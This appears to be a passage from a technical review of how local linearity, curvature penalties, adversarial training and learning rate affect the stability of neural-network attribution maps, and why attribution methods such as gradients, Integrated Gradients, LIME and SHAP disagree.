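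They relaxed the problem by relying on the fact that rescaling a unit does not move its edge. In the example network f(x1, x2) = x1 + 3·max(0, x2 − 0.5), the unit has z = −0.05 and a gradient of length 1 at A = (0.5, 0.45). Multiplying the unit's weight and constant by 20, and dividing the 3 by 20, keeps the network's output the same. The unit then has z = −1 and a gradient of length 20, so the margin is still 0.05. Training can therefore require every |z| to be at least 1 without ruling out any margin. Each unit's |z|/‖∇z‖ is then at least 1/‖∇z‖, so shorter gradients guarantee a larger margin.

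Lee and colleagues then replaced the strict requirement with a hinge penalty, which gives each unit the cost

‖∇z‖² + C·max(0, 1 − |z|).

The second term is zero when |z| is at least 1 and grows as the unit gets closer to switching. A support vector machine uses a similar formula to keep data points away from the boundary between two classes, but here the boundary is where the unit switches, so the penalty needs no labels. The robust local linearity (ROLL) loss averages this penalty over many or all units, so that each input trains more than one unit.

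The slow part is computing ‖∇z‖² for every unit. It is a sum of squared slopes, one per feature, so summing the squared slopes for a few random features and scaling the result gives the right total on average. With three of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, a training step took 3.0 milliseconds, compared with 26.7 with all the pixels and 1.3 without the penalty. Accuracy and margins were comparable to those from the full loss.

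On MNIST, the penalty worked well:

| Training | Accuracy | Median region margin | Median single-pixel distance to the edge | Regions containing the 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0053 | 10,000 |
| ROLL | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.053 | 9,986 |
| Stronger ROLL | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.159 | 8,523 |

Lee and colleagues describe the gains as about tenfold at equal accuracy and thirtyfold when accuracy drops by one percentage point. Those figures match the growth in single-pixel distances, but the median region margin grew more, by about 15 and 50 times respectively. In the network with 97% accuracy, changing any one pixel of a typical image by up to 40 grey levels leaves the gradient unchanged. Some of this network's linear regions contained both an image of a 1 and an image of a 7, so the two images have identical gradients for any given logit.

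For photographs, the gain was much smaller. Lee and colleagues took an 18-layer residual network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on Caltech-256. They then changed each image slightly and summed the absolute changes in the gradient over all the colour values. The penalty lowered the median sum from 777.4 to 732.0, or about 6%, for random changes, and from 1,118.2 to 1,046.7 for the worst changes they found. For the least stable image, the sum under random changes fell by 28%. Accuracy was 80.8% with the penalty and 80.7% without it.

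Even the 6% may overstate the improvement in stability. The distance is absolute, so shorter gradients reduce it even if they vary just as much relative to their length, and the ROLL loss penalises gradient length in every hidden unit. Lee and colleagues do not explain why the effect was so weak. One possible reason is that the images they compared were many linear regions apart, and a larger margin does not limit how much the gradient changes beyond the first region's boundary.

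### Smooth units and curvature penalties

Smooth units remove the jumps in the gradient at the edges of linear regions. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) trained networks with softplus units from the start. Earlier work by Dombrowski and others had swapped them in only to compute the explanation. The 2020 paper proves that the size of a fully connected network's Hessian has an upper bound proportional to the activation function's largest second derivative. For a softplus of sharpness k, that derivative is k/4, so halving k halves the bound if the weights stay the same size. Larger weights raise the bound, so the researchers also used weight decay.

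Their third technique penalises the sum of the Hessian's squared entries. Calculating this sum exactly takes one backward pass per pixel, so they estimated it as ‖Hv‖², where v is a random vector with independent standard normal entries. The average of ‖Hv‖² equals the sum, and each estimate takes two backward passes. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) includes an exact Hessian penalty in its comparisons, but only on three tabular datasets, because the calculation is usually infeasible. It proposes training for a stable ranking of the features instead.

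Dombrowski and colleagues tested a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range and correlated the attribution maps from before and after:

| Method | Ordinary network | All three techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
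| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

(Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network.)

Correlation does not depend on overall scale, so smaller gradients cannot explain these improvements. Each technique also helped on its own. With moderate settings, accuracy stayed close to its maximum of 88%, but it fell when k was below 5 or the penalties were strong. The noise was random, so these figures do not measure robustness to inputs deliberately chosen to change the map.

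Srinivas and colleagues learn the sharpness k of each layer's activation function during training. An ordinary softplus cannot become very smooth, because its output at z = 0 is log(2)/k, which grows without limit as k shrinks. Subtracting this constant gives a centred softplus, which approaches the line z/2 as k shrinks and a ReLU as k grows. A penalty on k pushes each layer towards linearity.

The slopes of the layers matter too. If f(x) = g(h(x)) is a function of one variable, its normalised curvature satisfies

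|f″/f′| ≤ |h″/h′| + |g″/g′|·|h′|.

In a network that applies h and then g, the curvature of g adds more to the network's curvature if h stretches the distances between inputs. Srinivas and colleagues therefore rescale each layer's weights so that the layer cannot stretch any distance, and penalise the stretching that batch normalisation can add. The penalty depends on the network's parameters, not on the data, so it avoids the extra backward passes that a Hessian penalty needs.

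They compared several kinds of training for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100. In the table below, the attack can move an image by a straight-line distance of 0.1, and the times are for one pass through the training data.

| Training | Normalised curvature | Gradient length | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 270.9 | 19.7 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 100 |
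| Softplus and weight decay | 70.4 | 18.1 | 77.4% | 38.0% | 100 |
| Low-curvature network | 69.5 | 22.0 | 77.3% | 39.7% | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 89.5 | 8.9 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 270 |
| Low-curvature network and gradient penalty | 25.3 | 9.9 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 350 |
| Adversarial training | 63.8 | 8.0 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 500 |

The redesigned layers were barely better than softplus units with weight decay, which took no more compute than ordinary training. Adding a gradient penalty to the redesigned layers cut the curvature to less than a tenth of the original.

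Under random noise, the gradients of the low-curvature networks changed about a tenth as much, relative to their length, as those of the ordinary network. The changes closely followed the C‖d‖ rule, where C is the normalised curvature and ‖d‖ is the size of the step. By that rule, a step of about 0.004 can still change the best network's gradient by 10%, while a step of about 0.0004 can do the same to the ordinary network's.

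### Why adversarial training can flatten gradients

Adversarial training aims for stable outputs, but it also lowers curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, explain this with a second-order approximation of the loss. For a step r from x,

loss(x + r) ≈ loss(x) + g·r + ½ r·Hr,

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. An attacker can exploit either term. Even if the gradient is short at x, high curvature makes it grow along the way. If ν is the largest curvature in any direction, raising the loss by an amount c takes a step of at least

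(‖g‖/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, this distance falls from about 1 when ν is near zero to 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.33 when ν = 12. Training against attacks therefore favours low curvature as well as small gradients.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took ordinary networks and trained them briefly on adversarial examples, which sharply reduced the curvature of the loss. They then penalised curvature directly, without generating adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under attack from zero to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training, so reduced curvature probably accounts for much of adversarial training's protection. Both methods lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 94.9% to 81.2% with the penalty and to 79.4% with adversarial training.

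After the brief adversarial training, the direction of greatest curvature also aligned more closely with the gradient. The average absolute cosine between them rose from 0.43 to 0.90. Curvature along the gradient changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so the remaining curvature would do less to change the ranking of the features.

### Why stable outputs and stable attributions differ

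Adversarial training does not penalise a change in the gradient unless the change affects the output. Suppose the gradient of a function with two features moves from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01) over a small step. The output hardly changes, so adversarial training does little to prevent this, but the feature ranking reverses.

On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the low-curvature network had about a quarter of the ordinary network's curvature, but its accuracy under attack was only two points higher because its gradients were just as long. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that low-curvature activation functions largely prevent a common problem in adversarial training, in which accuracy under attack gets worse on new images as training continues. This benefits the network's outputs but does not establish that its attributions become more stable.

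In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks that better resist attacks on their classifications also better resist attacks on their attribution maps. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with increasing amounts of adversarial training, then altered images to make their attribution maps resemble those of other images. The network with the most adversarial training had 34.9% accuracy under attack, compared with zero for the ordinary network, and its altered maps ended up about 1.4 times as far from their targets as the ordinary network's.

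Part of this apparent protection comes from the maps starting about 1.3 times as far away. The attack closed about 23% of the distance in the ordinary network and 21% in the network with the most adversarial training. Chen and colleagues also designed a training method that changed how easily an attacker could manipulate the maps but left accuracy under attack about the same.

### Adversarial training with feature-map smoothing

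In March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues reported that adversarial training can improve one measure of stability and worsen another. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added smoothing block. The block blurs the network's feature maps (grids of values computed from different parts of the image), mixes them, and adds the result back to the original maps. They placed it near the start of the network, where it worked best.

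The experiments used 1,000 test images each from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). Adversarial training kept the attribution maps more similar when noise was added to the images, and smoothing helped further.

Their other measure was the version of relative stability that divides by the change in the logits. Lower is better:

| Dataset | Method | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
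|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 or 4.16 |
| Imagenette | Gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Imagenette | Integrated Gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

(Bhusal and colleagues give two different values for one of the CIFAR-10 results.)

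Adversarial training made this score worse in all six comparisons. Smoothing usually reversed only part of this effect. The two measures can disagree because adversarial training makes the logits respond less to noise. The score divides by the change in the logits, so a smaller change makes the score worse, even if the attribution has changed less.

On Imagenette, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 70.8%, and adding smoothing reduced it further to 66.6%. Accuracy under attack rose only from 1.6% to 12.2% with adversarial training alone and to 13.5% with smoothing added. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell by about 10 points with or without smoothing. Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision preferred the smoothed maps, and 58% chose them as the easiest to understand. Their ratings measure how convincing the maps look, not whether they are stable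 or correct.

### Raising the learning rate

The easiest approach is to change only the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Suppose the loss depends on one weight w as ½s·w², where s is the curvature. A step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηs)w. If ηs is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so training can settle only where s is below 2/η. Raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers this limit from 20 to 4.

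This curvature is with respect to the weights, whereas attributions depend on curvature with respect to the input. The two are related because a network multiplies its first-layer weights by the input, so a small change to either can have a similar effect on later layers. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour proved in May 2026 that, under certain assumptions, a higher learning rate leads to lower input curvature on average (*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*). The proof assumes that training has nearly converged and that a ratio computed from the sizes of the layers' values, weights and gradients does not fall as the learning rate rises. They checked the second assumption on a small MNIST network.

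They then trained a 50-layer residual network and a vision transformer from scratch on Imagenette. For each image, they searched for a nearby input that changed the direction of the gradient of the log-probability as much as possible. They scaled the gradients at the image and the nearby input to length 1 and reported the distance between the two gradients, which is at most 2.

| Training | Residual network: accuracy | Residual network: sensitivity | Transformer: accuracy | Transformer: sensitivity |
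|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Smoother units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smoother units added after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

Training with a high learning rate did about as well as training with the gradient penalty, which took roughly four times as long. Stable attributions alone don't show that training worked, since the residual network in the last row had perfectly stable attributions but was guessing among ten classes.

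The improvement may be smaller for networks trained in practice. Mehrpanah and colleagues kept the lower learning rate well below the point where training fails, so that every alternative method would also work at that rate. That network was six points less accurate than the one trained at the high rate, so a practitioner tuning for accuracy might already have chosen a higher rate. The transformer also needed a learning rate ten times lower in its final layer to train reliably.

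The gains often did not carry over to attributions based on attention, the weights a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input. High learning rates concentrate those weights on fewer parts, so an altered input can shift them more. The usual attention formula forces the weights to add up to 1. Replacing it with a formula that lacks this constraint allowed the higher learning rate to help attention-based attributions too.

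### Larger datasets

The benefit of adversarial training for attributions has been hard to reproduce on larger datasets. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) found that it made Integrated Gradients more stable on four smaller datasets of digits, clothing, traffic signs and flowers, but they conclude that the advantage "disappears in larger datasets".

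In their ImageNet experiment, they used 50-layer residual networks and randomly moved each pixel value up or down by a fixed amount. They measured what share of the top-ranked pixels stayed top-ranked. They also counted near matches, within three pixels in each direction, because a highlighted area that shifts by one pixel can look unchanged to a person but score badly.

| Method | Exact matches: ordinary | Exact matches: adversarial | Near matches: ordinary | Near matches: adversarial |
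|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

Adversarial training more than halved the exact matches for the gradient but nearly doubled them for DeepLIFT. Counting near matches removes most of the difference for the gradient and all of it for Integrated Gradients, so "disappears" fairly describes the difference for those two methods but not for DeepLIFT.

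This seems to conflict with the Swin Transformer results described earlier, in which adversarial training on ImageNet cut normalised curvature from about 10,000 to about 2. The size of the input changes could explain the apparent conflict. Even in that flatter network, the gradient can change by as much as its own length after a step of about 0.5, and changing every colour value in a 224 × 224 image by one grey level is a step of about 1.5. A network can therefore become thousands of times flatter at the image and still have unstable gradients under noise that nobody would notice. This explanation is untested because the two experiments used different networks.

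### How strong the causal evidence is

For the plain gradient, part of the claim that local linearity makes attributions more consistent is mathematically true, because limiting curvature throughout a region limits how much the gradient can change there. It is unclear whether training can lower curvature enough, over a wide enough region, to make a practical difference.

Dombrowski and colleagues' Hessian penalty provides the best experimental evidence that training a network to be more locally linear can make its attributions more stable. The penalty targets curvature directly and barely changed the size of the weights, and attributions became steadily more stable as the penalty increased. Results from the other methods are harder to interpret because those methods change several things at once. Adversarial training makes gradients smaller and can change which features a network uses, and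 the high learning rate also made the networks more accurate.

This evidence is strong for convolutional networks on 32 × 32 pixel images. At 224 × 224 pixels, it comes mainly from networks trained from scratch to distinguish ten classes. For photographs with hundreds of classes, the direct tests are by Lee and colleagues, who found a 6% improvement on Caltech-256, and Kamath and colleagues, who found mixed results on ImageNet. Neither test shows that training for linearity makes attributions reliably stable at that scale.

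## How much attribution methods disagree, and why

Two methods can each give stable attributions and still contradict each other on the same prediction. To measure how often this happens, Krishna and colleagues proposed six scores for how similar two attributions are, based on interviews with 25 data scientists. Sixteen of the 25 looked at the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score, as well as the top features and their order and signs.

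### Six agreement scores

Four of the scores compare the k features with the largest scores in each attribution, ignoring sign when ranking:

- **Feature agreement** is the share of the top k features that appear on both lists.
- **Rank agreement** counts only the shared features that have the same position on both lists.
- **Sign agreement** counts only the shared features whose scores have the same sign.
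- **Signed rank agreement** requires the same position and the same sign.

The other two compare any set of features the user picks, often all of them:

- **Rank correlation** is Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, from −1 to 1.
- **Pairwise rank agreement** is the share of feature pairs that both attributions put in the same order.

Suppose three methods score the same four features. P gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1), Q gives (0.4, −0.5, 0.2, 0.1), and R gives (0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4). With k = 2, the scores are:

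| Score | P and Q | P and R |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sign agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rank correlation | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.83 | 0.5 |

P and Q have the same top two features in the opposite order, so their feature agreement is perfect and their rank agreement is zero. For n features whose ranks differ by d, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6·Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). Here two of the four features move by one place each, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Q is closer to P than R is by three of the scores, and R is closer by two.

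Rank correlation also does not reflect that P and Q give the second feature opposite signs. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a more extreme case, in which two attributions have a rank correlation of 1.00 but their scores have an ordinary correlation of −0.83.

The scores also have different baselines. Two unrelated rankings have an average rank correlation of 0 but an average pairwise agreement of 0.5. With seven features and k = 5, any two top-five lists share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6.

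### Disagreement on real data

Krishna and colleagues compared the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP on four datasets. Two were tables. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. On each table they trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of tree-based model, to which the gradient methods do not apply. For the other two datasets, they used a recurrent network on news sentences and an 18-layer residual network on photographs.

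On COMPAS, KernelSHAP used all 128 on-off combinations of the seven features, so its scores had no sampling noise. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods still gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, possibly because it has more features and so allows more orderings.

On the news sentences, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. Random rankings would score only about 0.02, because the sentences averaged about 44 words.

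The strongest and weakest agreement both occurred on the photographs. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of an image, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Because the methods differed as well as the features, these figures do not show how much the choice of feature matters by itself.

Rankings can also make methods seem to disagree more than they do. Koenen and Wright repeated the COMPAS comparison and found the same disagreement within single predictions. But when they looked at one feature at a time across many defendants, the scores from contribution-type methods rose and fell together.

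### Disagreement on a linear model

Attribution methods disagreed even on logistic regression, which has an exactly linear logit and is therefore the closest thing in these experiments to a control without curvature. Krishna and colleagues found the same pattern in logistic regressions and neural networks. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which measure slopes, agreed strongly with each other, as did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which measure contributions. Pairs with one method from each group disagreed strongly.

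They say the methods disagreed at least as much on the neural networks as on the logistic regressions, and suggest that disagreement may increase with model complexity. This is weak evidence about the effect of nonlinearity, because the networks may have learned little useful structure that a linear model lacked. The two kinds of model were equally accurate on COMPAS, at 84%, and the logistic regression was more accurate on German Credit, at 74% against 70%.

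Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, give numbers for the linear case. They trained a logistic regression on home-equity credit data with 23 features and compared each method's attributions with the model's coefficients, averaging over 1,000 test inputs:

| Method | Rank correlation | Feature agreement | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
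| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.910 | 0.682 |
| Gradient times input | 0.291 | 0.205 | 0.029 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.195 | 0.029 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.149 | 0.046 |

The gradient ranks the features exactly as the coefficients do, so 0.291 is also the average rank correlation between the gradient and SHAP. SHAP does worse than random scores on rank agreement. The logit has no curvature, so curvature cannot explain either result.

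The perfect result for Integrated Gradients is odd, because multiplying by each feature's distance from the baseline would normally change the ranking. Agarwal and colleagues probably used a version without the multiplication. If so, a single software setting grouped Integrated Gradients with the methods that don't multiply rather than the ones that do. This would also explain why it disagrees with gradient times input here but agrees with it in Krishna and colleagues' experiments.

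*Rule of Thumb* (2026) objects to using coefficients as the correct answer. They are the same for every input, so the comparison favours methods that give every applicant the same explanation. The objection is fair if the aim is to explain why a particular applicant was refused, but giving every applicant the same coefficients is correct if the aim is to find out how the model responds to changes in its inputs.

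### Interactions between features

Contribution-type methods can disagree even when they share a baseline and the function looks linear in each feature. For example, f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 is a straight line in x1 for any fixed x2, and a straight line in x2 for any fixed x1, so plots of one feature at a time would show no curvature. The function curves only when both features change together.

At the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), switching on x1 alone leaves the output at 0. Switching off x1 while x2 stays on lowers the output from 1 to 0. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) call the first change the pure effect of x1, which is 0 here, and the second its full effect, which is 1. Occlusion measures the full effect. The Shapley value averages the effect of x1 over both orders of switching on the inputs and gives 0.5.

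Herbinger and colleagues prove that if two attribution methods fill in absent features in the same way, their scores for a feature can differ only by a weighted sum of the interactions that involve that feature. In an additive function, which is a sum of separate functions of single features, every interaction is zero, so the methods agree no matter how curved those functions are.

The earlier example network f(x1, x2) = x1 + 3·max(0, x2 − 0.5) is additive, so Integrated Gradients, occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP all gave (0.5, 0.3) at B even though the network's slope changes between B and the baseline.

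### Correlated features

When features are correlated, two common approaches fill in an absent one differently. The marginal approach draws its value from the whole dataset, regardless of which features are present, while the conditional approach draws only values that are plausible given those features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two give the same result in general only if the features are independent.

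Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that this matters even for linear models. Their example is f = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 at the input (1, 1, 1), where each feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Marginal Shapley values are (1, 2, 3), whatever the correlations. Now suppose x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.8. Learning that x2 = 1 raises the expected value of x3 from 0 to 0.8, so x2 gets credit for part of x3's effect:

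1. If x2 comes first, the expected output rises by 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4.
2. If x2 comes after x3, it rises by only 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, because x3 has already revealed most of x2.
3. The average is 2.4, and the same calculation gives x3 a score of 2.6.

The conditional attribution is therefore (1, 2.4, 2.6). If the model did not use x2 and computed x1 + 3x3, x2 would still get a score of 1.2.

Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a linear model that predicted deaths within five years. Conditional Shapley values still gave it credit because it was correlated with features the model did use. This credit is misleading if the question is which inputs the model uses, but it is useful for checking whether the model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature that its designers removed.

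They recommend choosing between marginal and conditional scores based on purpose. For a loan model, they set each applicant's top-ranked features to their averages one by one, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was close to guaranteed, because for a linear model a feature's marginal score equals the change in the prediction when that feature is set to its average. In a simulated drug-response study, 40 of 1,000 genes affected the outcome, and the conditional ranking recovered more of them than the marginal ranking did.

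### The choice of replacement

Methods that hide part of an image have to put something in its place. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (July 2026) tested how much the replacement matters for a network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images. They replaced one patch at a time and measured how much the predicted probability of water changed in the rest of the flooded area. They varied only the replacement and the patch's size and shape.

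Water usually looks dark on radar, so filling a patch with the darkest value in the image removes dry land and also adds something like water. In the resulting maps, dry land was the most important evidence for the flood. Filling patches with the average value of dry land gave different maps, in which water supported the prediction in some groups of images and counted against it in others. Shuffling the pixels within a patch, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement, highlighted the shoreline.

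Two of the other replacements, a constant drawn from the patch's surroundings and a patch from another image, gave maps similar to those from the dry-land average. Most of the dataset is dry land, so these replacements usually represent dry land too. Large patches had larger scores but often covered both water and land, so a single score mixed the effects of the two.

To check the maps, Schlegel and Hänsch deleted image regions, starting with those each map ranked highest, and tracked the overlap between predicted and true water. With the darkest-value maps, the overlap stayed near 0.8 until the deletions reached the water, so the network's predictions did not depend most on the land those maps ranked first. With the dry-land maps, the overlap fell to about 0.3 within the first 10% of deletions in images with very little water, but it fell slowly in groups where those maps also ranked land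 first.

The check requires choosing what to put in place of a deleted region. Schlegel and Hänsch first tried adding noise, but the network identified every noisy region as water. They then replaced water with the average value of land. The dry-land maps also use that value, so the test may favour them.

Changing what replaces a patch changes the patch's score even on a linear model, so different maps do not necessarily mean that the network is nonlinear. Schlegel and Hänsch did not measure how linear their network was.

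### Regions where methods agree

Herbinger and colleagues' method, GRANITE, divides the input space into regions based on the disagreement between two chosen attribution methods. It builds a decision tree that splits the data on one feature at a time, choosing the split that most reduces this disagreement. It then explains each input by comparing it only with others in the same region.

Their example is f = 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4, where x2 and x3 are each either −1 or 1, and x4 tends to be close to x3. Over the whole dataset, the pure effect of x1 is zero, because x2 is as often negative as positive, while its full effect is 3·x1·x2. Splitting the data on x2 makes the term 3·x1 in one region and −3·x1 in the other, so the pure and full effects of x1 match within each region. Splitting on x3 removes the disagreement between marginal and conditional scores for x4, because x3 is then constant within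 each region and knowing x4 gives no further information about it.

They also tested GRANITE on hourly bicycle rentals. The tree separated working days from other days, since rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. For a neural network, using up to eight regions cut the disagreement between pure and full effects to 3% of its original size on test data. A separate set of regions cut the disagreement between marginal and conditional effects to 11%.

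Part of these reductions may come from smaller scores. Inputs in the same region are more alike, so a feature used for splitting varies less and contributes less relative to the region's average. If each region contained only one input, every contribution would be zero and all the methods would agree.

GRANITE's regions differ from linear regions, and a function can have more of either kind. The function x1² + x2² is additive, so with independent features a single GRANITE region covers all inputs, but its gradient changes everywhere, so it has no linear region of any size. The ReLU example network is also additive, so it needs only one GRANITE region, but it has two linear regions. A linear function has one linear region, but if its features are correlated, GRANITE may need several regions before marginal and conditional scores agree.

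A linear function has no interactions, so if a network is linear throughout a GRANITE region, its pure and full effects agree there. But GRANITE does not compare slopes with contributions, and it cannot make a gradient agree with a Shapley value. It also works best when effects change abruptly. For x1·x2 with continuous features, halving a region weakens the interaction but never removes it, so close agreement can take many regions.

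### Disagreement as a defect or as information

Krishna and colleagues treat disagreement as a problem, mainly because people have no good way of resolving it. They showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of attributions for the COMPAS network, choosing for each pair of methods the defendant on whom the two rankings agreed most. Even so, in 68% of responses, participants judged that the attributions mostly or completely disagreed.

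When participants saw a disagreement involving KernelSHAP, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time, often because they considered it suitable for tabular data or knew it better. They chose gradient times input only 7% of the time. Of the fourteen participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules, such as choosing a favourite or well-documented method. Five had no way of deciding, and two would measure faithfulness.

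Schwarzschild and colleagues want developers who train a model to be able to control how much attribution methods disagree about it. They argue that if methods agree, the choice between them matters less to the people affected. They also accept that agreement alone does not make a model more interpretable.

The other view is that disagreement can reveal something about the model. The gap between pure and full effects shows which features interact. The shuffled flood images show that the network depends on clear shorelines, which was less obvious with the other replacements. Such comparisons are informative only when the methods' settings otherwise match.

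Whether to remove a disagreement therefore depends on its cause. If the cause is an arbitrary baseline, choosing the baseline deliberately is enough, without changing the model. Removing a disagreement caused by interactions means removing the interactions from the model, which for the bicycle data would generally make it predict the same rush-hour effect on Sundays as on Mondays.

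## Does linearity alone make attribution methods agree?

A linear network has no curvature and no interactions, so training a network to be more linear should remove two of the reasons attribution methods disagree. In 2023, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether more linear networks produce more agreement and concluded that linearity alone is not enough. The test was a small part of their work on consensus training, which adds a loss term that rewards agreement between two attribution methods.

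### How consensus training works

Schwarzschild and colleagues used three tabular datasets, each with two roughly balanced classes. Bank Marketing has six features, and California Housing and Electricity have seven each. The training sets contain about 8,000 to 29,000 examples. Each network had three hidden layers of 100 units.

Training minimises

(1 − λ)·(classification loss) − λ·[μ·s + (1 − μ)·p].

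Here p is the Pearson correlation between the gradient and Integrated Gradients for the same input, and s is the correlation between their rankings of the features by size. λ sets the weight of agreement relative to accuracy. μ divides the reward between the two correlations and was 0.75 in most of the experiments. Ranks change in jumps, so gradient descent can't optimize them directly, and the researchers used a smooth approximation instead.

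The published formula has a plus sign where the formula above has a minus sign. Minimising it would reward disagreement, but agreement rose in the experiments, so the plus sign is almost certainly a misprint. The published correlation formula also divides by the lengths of the two vectors without first subtracting their averages, so two identical rankings of seven features would have a correlation of 0.2 instead of 1.

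Schwarzschild and colleagues chose these two methods partly because both are differentiable, which training requires. They also expected this pair to push the network towards linearity. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path to the input, and the simplest way to make that average match the gradient at the input is to keep the gradient constant along the path.

### Gains in agreement and costs in accuracy

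On California Housing, consensus training with λ = 0.5 raised pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients from 87% to 96% on test data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was in the loss, rose from 56% to 79%. Seven features form 21 pairs, so the number of pairs that SmoothGrad and LIME ordered the same way rose from about 12 to about 17. Unrelated rankings would agree on 10 or 11 pairs on average.

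This extra agreement made the networks less accurate. The table gives test accuracy with μ = 0.75:

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 79.0% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable if the network still beats a linear model, since otherwise people would be better off using the linear model. Every network in the table meets this condition. However, on California Housing with λ = 0.5 and μ = 0, which rewards only the Pearson correlation, accuracy fell to 80.3%, below the linear model's 81.5%. With two other settings on that dataset, the network beat the linear model by less than one standard error.

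The drop in performance looks larger when we compare it with the network's original gain over the linear model. With λ = 0.5, consensus training removed about half of that gain on California Housing, 15% on Electricity and almost none on Bank Marketing.

### The random-feature check

Methods could also agree more because their attributions have all become uninformative. To check for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones, which cannot help a network predict anything new. They then counted how often at least one random feature appeared among a method's top five. Random scores would let one in over 98% of the time. The figures are percentages for ordinary training, followed by consensus training with λ = 0.5:

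| Method | Bank Marketing | California Housing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.4, 25.1 | 22.6, 21.2 | 11.8, 9.1 |
| SHAP | 17.1, 12.0 | 8.7, 20.4 | 16.0, 9.5 |
| Gradient | 1.1, 0.1 | 0.0, 1.4 | 4.0, 1.7 |
| Gradient times input | 43.2, 34.9 | 24.8, 25.9 | 15.8, 8.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 1.4 | 0.9, 0.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 43.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.9 | 6.8, 3.1 |

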